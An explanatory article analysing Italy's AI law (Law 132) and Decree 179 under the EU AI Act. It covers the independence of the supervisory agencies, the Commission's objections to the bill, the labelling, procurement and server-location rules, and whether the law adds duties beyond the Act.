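Italy was first to pass a national AI law, but it was late with the parts the Act made compulsory. Member states had to name their authorities and set penalties by 2 August 2025. Law 132 took effect two months after that deadline and Decree 179 more than 14 months after it.

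The agencies may also lack the staff to use their powers. The AI Act requires states to give their authorities adequate money, technology and people, but the draft of Decree 179 relied on existing resources. Inspecting AI systems takes engineers who can examine training data and test models, and they are expensive to hire.

### Are the agencies independent enough?

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". AgID and ACN have their own staff and budgets, but both answer to the government. The prime minister appoints the head of ACN and can remove them. By contrast, parliament elects the four members of the Garante for a single seven-year term.

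In March 2024, before the government had presented its bill, the Garante told parliament and the government that the independence requirement followed from the "constitutional" character of the EU's AI rules, meaning that they protect fundamental rights as well as regulate products (Garante Privacy, 2024). It proposed itself as the AI authority. The Garante had an institutional interest in this outcome, but it also had relevant experience, since data protection law already covers many automated decisions.

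A memorandum for a February 2024 hearing, in the records of the Camera dei deputati (2024), gives a more philosophical argument for the same position. It draws on the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who held that majority rule has limits where individual liberties are concerned. On this view, a government shouldn't control the body that protects people's rights against AI, because it has a majority behind it.

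Butti told Astorri that it was "a political choice" to use two agencies within the prime minister's office that had specific skills. AgID already helped public bodies adopt AI, and ACN dealt with cybersecurity. He added that Spain had made a similar choice but had created a new agency.

These are good reasons to expect the agencies to be competent, but they don't show that the agencies are independent, and the agencies' existing work can make them less so. Law 132 also makes AgID responsible for promoting AI, so it has to encourage the industry while deciding who may certify its products. ACN may have to inspect systems used by the government that appoints its head. One example is software that helps decide who receives public benefits, which is high-risk under the AI Act and isn't on the list of uses reserved for the Garante.

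It is less clear whether this breaches the AI Act. EU data protection law requires authorities to act with "complete independence" and free from outside influence. Article 70 is weaker, and the EU could have copied the stronger wording if it had wanted every AI authority to meet that standard. Other countries made different choices. According to Villani's *Il sistema di vigilanza sull'applicazione dell'AI Act* (2024), by 2024 Spain had its new agency, the Netherlands had chosen its privacy authority and Austria its telecoms regulator. A government agency can probably satisfy article 70 if ministers don't interfere in its individual decisions, but neither Law 132 nor Butti's explanation gives much assurance that they won't.

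The opposition wanted a new body, and 37 senators presented a bill on 25 September 2024 to create a national authority for AI and neurotechnologies, *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (Basso, Boccia and colleagues, 2024). The Hermes Center, a digital rights group, also campaigned for an independent authority. Parliament kept AgID and ACN. A new body would have been easier to insulate from ministers, but with less than a year until the EU's deadline, Italy would have struggled to set one up and recruit its experts in time.

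The AI Act is much stricter about the uses listed in article 74(8). For these, a country must choose either its data protection authority or another body that meets the independence standards of Directive 2016/680, the EU's law on data protection in policing. AgID and ACN would have had difficulty meeting those standards. Law 132 didn't resolve this. It only left the Garante's existing powers intact, as a speaker explained in the final Senate debate (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). Decree 179 resolved it a year later by making the Garante the authority for these uses.

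This is close to the compromise Cappai (2025) sought in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, with the Garante still protecting personal data but not taking over AI policy as a whole. It also places the strongest safeguard where the state has the most power over people. The dispute is now mainly about the large remaining area that ACN supervises.

### What the Commission objected to

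EU countries must send the Commission their draft technical rules, including rules on online services, and normally wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission thinks a draft would obstruct trade within the EU, it can issue a detailed opinion. The country must then wait longer, up to six months in total for most rules, and tell the Commission how it will respond.

Italy sent the Commission its AI bill in the summer of 2024 and received a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, in early November. Accounts differ on what the opinion covered. Camilla Burelli, an EU law scholar at the University of Milan, reports in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (2025), relying on an annex to the Chamber's proceedings, that it concerned only two provisions, on public purchasing and on labelling AI content. The Hermes Center (2025), citing records of the Senate's committee on EU policy, reports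 that it also contained other remarks, including a reminder about Directive 2016/680.

Both accounts can be right if the Commission formally objected to two provisions and commented on others. The reminder probably concerned the uses in article 74(8), because that is where the AI Act refers to the directive. If so, Decree 179 has largely dealt with it. The Hermes Center instead presents the reminder as applying to Italy's AI authorities in general.

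The bill's labelling rules required a clear notice at the beginning and end of any broadcast or streamed content that AI had created or altered, even in part. They also required video platforms to let users declare that they had used AI. Burelli argued that the first requirement went beyond the AI Act's transparency requirements and that the second duplicated them. Copying an EU rule into national law can obscure where the duty comes from and lead countries to interpret it differently. Parliament deleted both requirements.

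**Public purchasing.** The bill told public bodies to steer their online purchasing platforms towards AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in Italian data centres. Burelli thought "critical" was too vague and that the preference for Italian sites might obstruct free movement within the EU. Some senators proposed adding data centres in other member states, but parliament instead changed the rule so that public bodies *may* prefer Italian sites, and replaced "critical" data with "strategic" data. In Italy's classification of public-sector data, "strategic" is the narrower category, covering data whose loss could harm national security. The final rule is therefore easier to defend, although it still puts data centres in other member states at a disadvantage.

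Burelli also identified several conflicts that, in her account, were not part of the formal objection. The clearest was the definition of an "AI model", which was broader than the AI Act's and could cause confusion. The Senate's committees amended the definitions, according to AssoSoftware's *Analisi e sintesi del DDL* (2025), and the law now borrows most of them from the Act. But Law 132 uses "AI models" for what the Act calls *general-purpose* AI models, which can perform many tasks, so it is unclear whether the term also covers a model built for one purpose, such as reading X-rays. Burelli still calls the term ambiguous in a later commentary, *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, and points out that the law has its own definition of "data".

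Parliament also changed two rules for particular sectors. The bill allowed courts to use AI only for legal research and for organising and simplifying their work. Burelli considered this an extra restriction that the AI Act didn't permit, and the final law drops it. In health care, the bill gave patients a right to information on the benefits of the AI and the logic behind its decisions. The final law only gives them a right to know that AI is involved. This avoids some overlap with EU law, but patients lose the most useful part of the right.

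### The rule on Italian servers

While parliament was softening the preference for Italian data centres, the Senate approved a much stricter text in March 2025 that required AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, except those used in military operations abroad. The stated reason was to protect the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data.

The Deputati PD dossier described this as a generic duty to use servers in Italy. Such a duty would have covered a town council's chatbot as well as a police database. It would also have been hard to reconcile with a 2018 EU regulation, which bans countries from requiring non-personal data to stay on their territory unless public security justifies it. A server's location doesn't guarantee control over the data, since a foreign company may own the server and be subject to its home country's laws.

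The Chamber deleted the rule in June 2025 with broad support, according to committee records (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). Public bodies can therefore run AI on servers outside Italy, subject to the country's existing rules on cloud services for sensitive public data. Law 132 retains only the optional preference for suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy.

### Does the law really add no new duties?

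A clause in Article 3 of Law 132 provides that the law creates no obligations for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. In September 2025, Butti described the Italian framework as "fully aligned" with the Act in an interview with Roncoroni (*I vantaggi dell'AI Act*). Some lawyers accepted the clause as a description of the whole law. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the law as adding only complementary provisions.

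This is roughly true for companies that develop AI, since Law 132 doesn't require them to carry out another risk assessment or obtain an Italian certificate. It is not true for many people who use AI, because Law 132 requires professionals to tell clients about AI and children under 14 to have parental consent, and the AI Act has no equivalent of either rule.

The clause can be read more narrowly, as covering only duties attached to the technology and not rules on how professionals treat their clients. But the AI Act also regulates people who use AI in their work, so the distinction isn't clear-cut. A judge would probably still enforce the specific duty to inform clients, since it would otherwise have no effect. The clause is more likely to matter when a provision is unclear, because a company could cite it to support the less demanding interpretation.

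An extra duty isn't automatically illegal, though. The AI Act expressly allows countries to give workers more protection when employers use AI. This should cover the rule in the June draft of Decree 179 that voided dismissals and other employment decisions made solely by an AI system.

Whether the law's other duties fit the Act depends on how much room the Act leaves to national law. In *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*, Butti defended the law's additions by arguing that defence, security and criminal liability lie outside the EU's powers. That is a good argument for defence and much of criminal law, but it is less convincing for health care and the professions. As Burelli points out, the Act applies across all sectors unless it makes an exception, so countries aren't free to set their own rules on doctors' use of AI just because the Act has no chapter on doctors.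 According to its preamble, countries also may not restrict the use of AI unless the Act explicitly allows it.

Burelli acknowledges that scholars disagree about how complete the EU's harmonisation is. A duty to tell clients about a chatbot seems likely to survive a legal challenge, because it barely restricts the use of AI. The requirement that professionals use AI only in a supporting role is more open to one, because it limits what they may do with a lawful product.

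The Commission doesn't appear to have opened an infringement procedure over Law 132, which Burelli warned could happen if parliament kept the conflicting provisions. It can still open one at any time, so the question remains open. It did intervene again in the summer of 2026, when its warning helped to change the draft decree on facial recognition. Even if the Commission doesn't act, Italian judges must set aside a national rule that conflicts with an EU regulation, so a professional facing disciplinary action over their use of AI could be the first to test the law.
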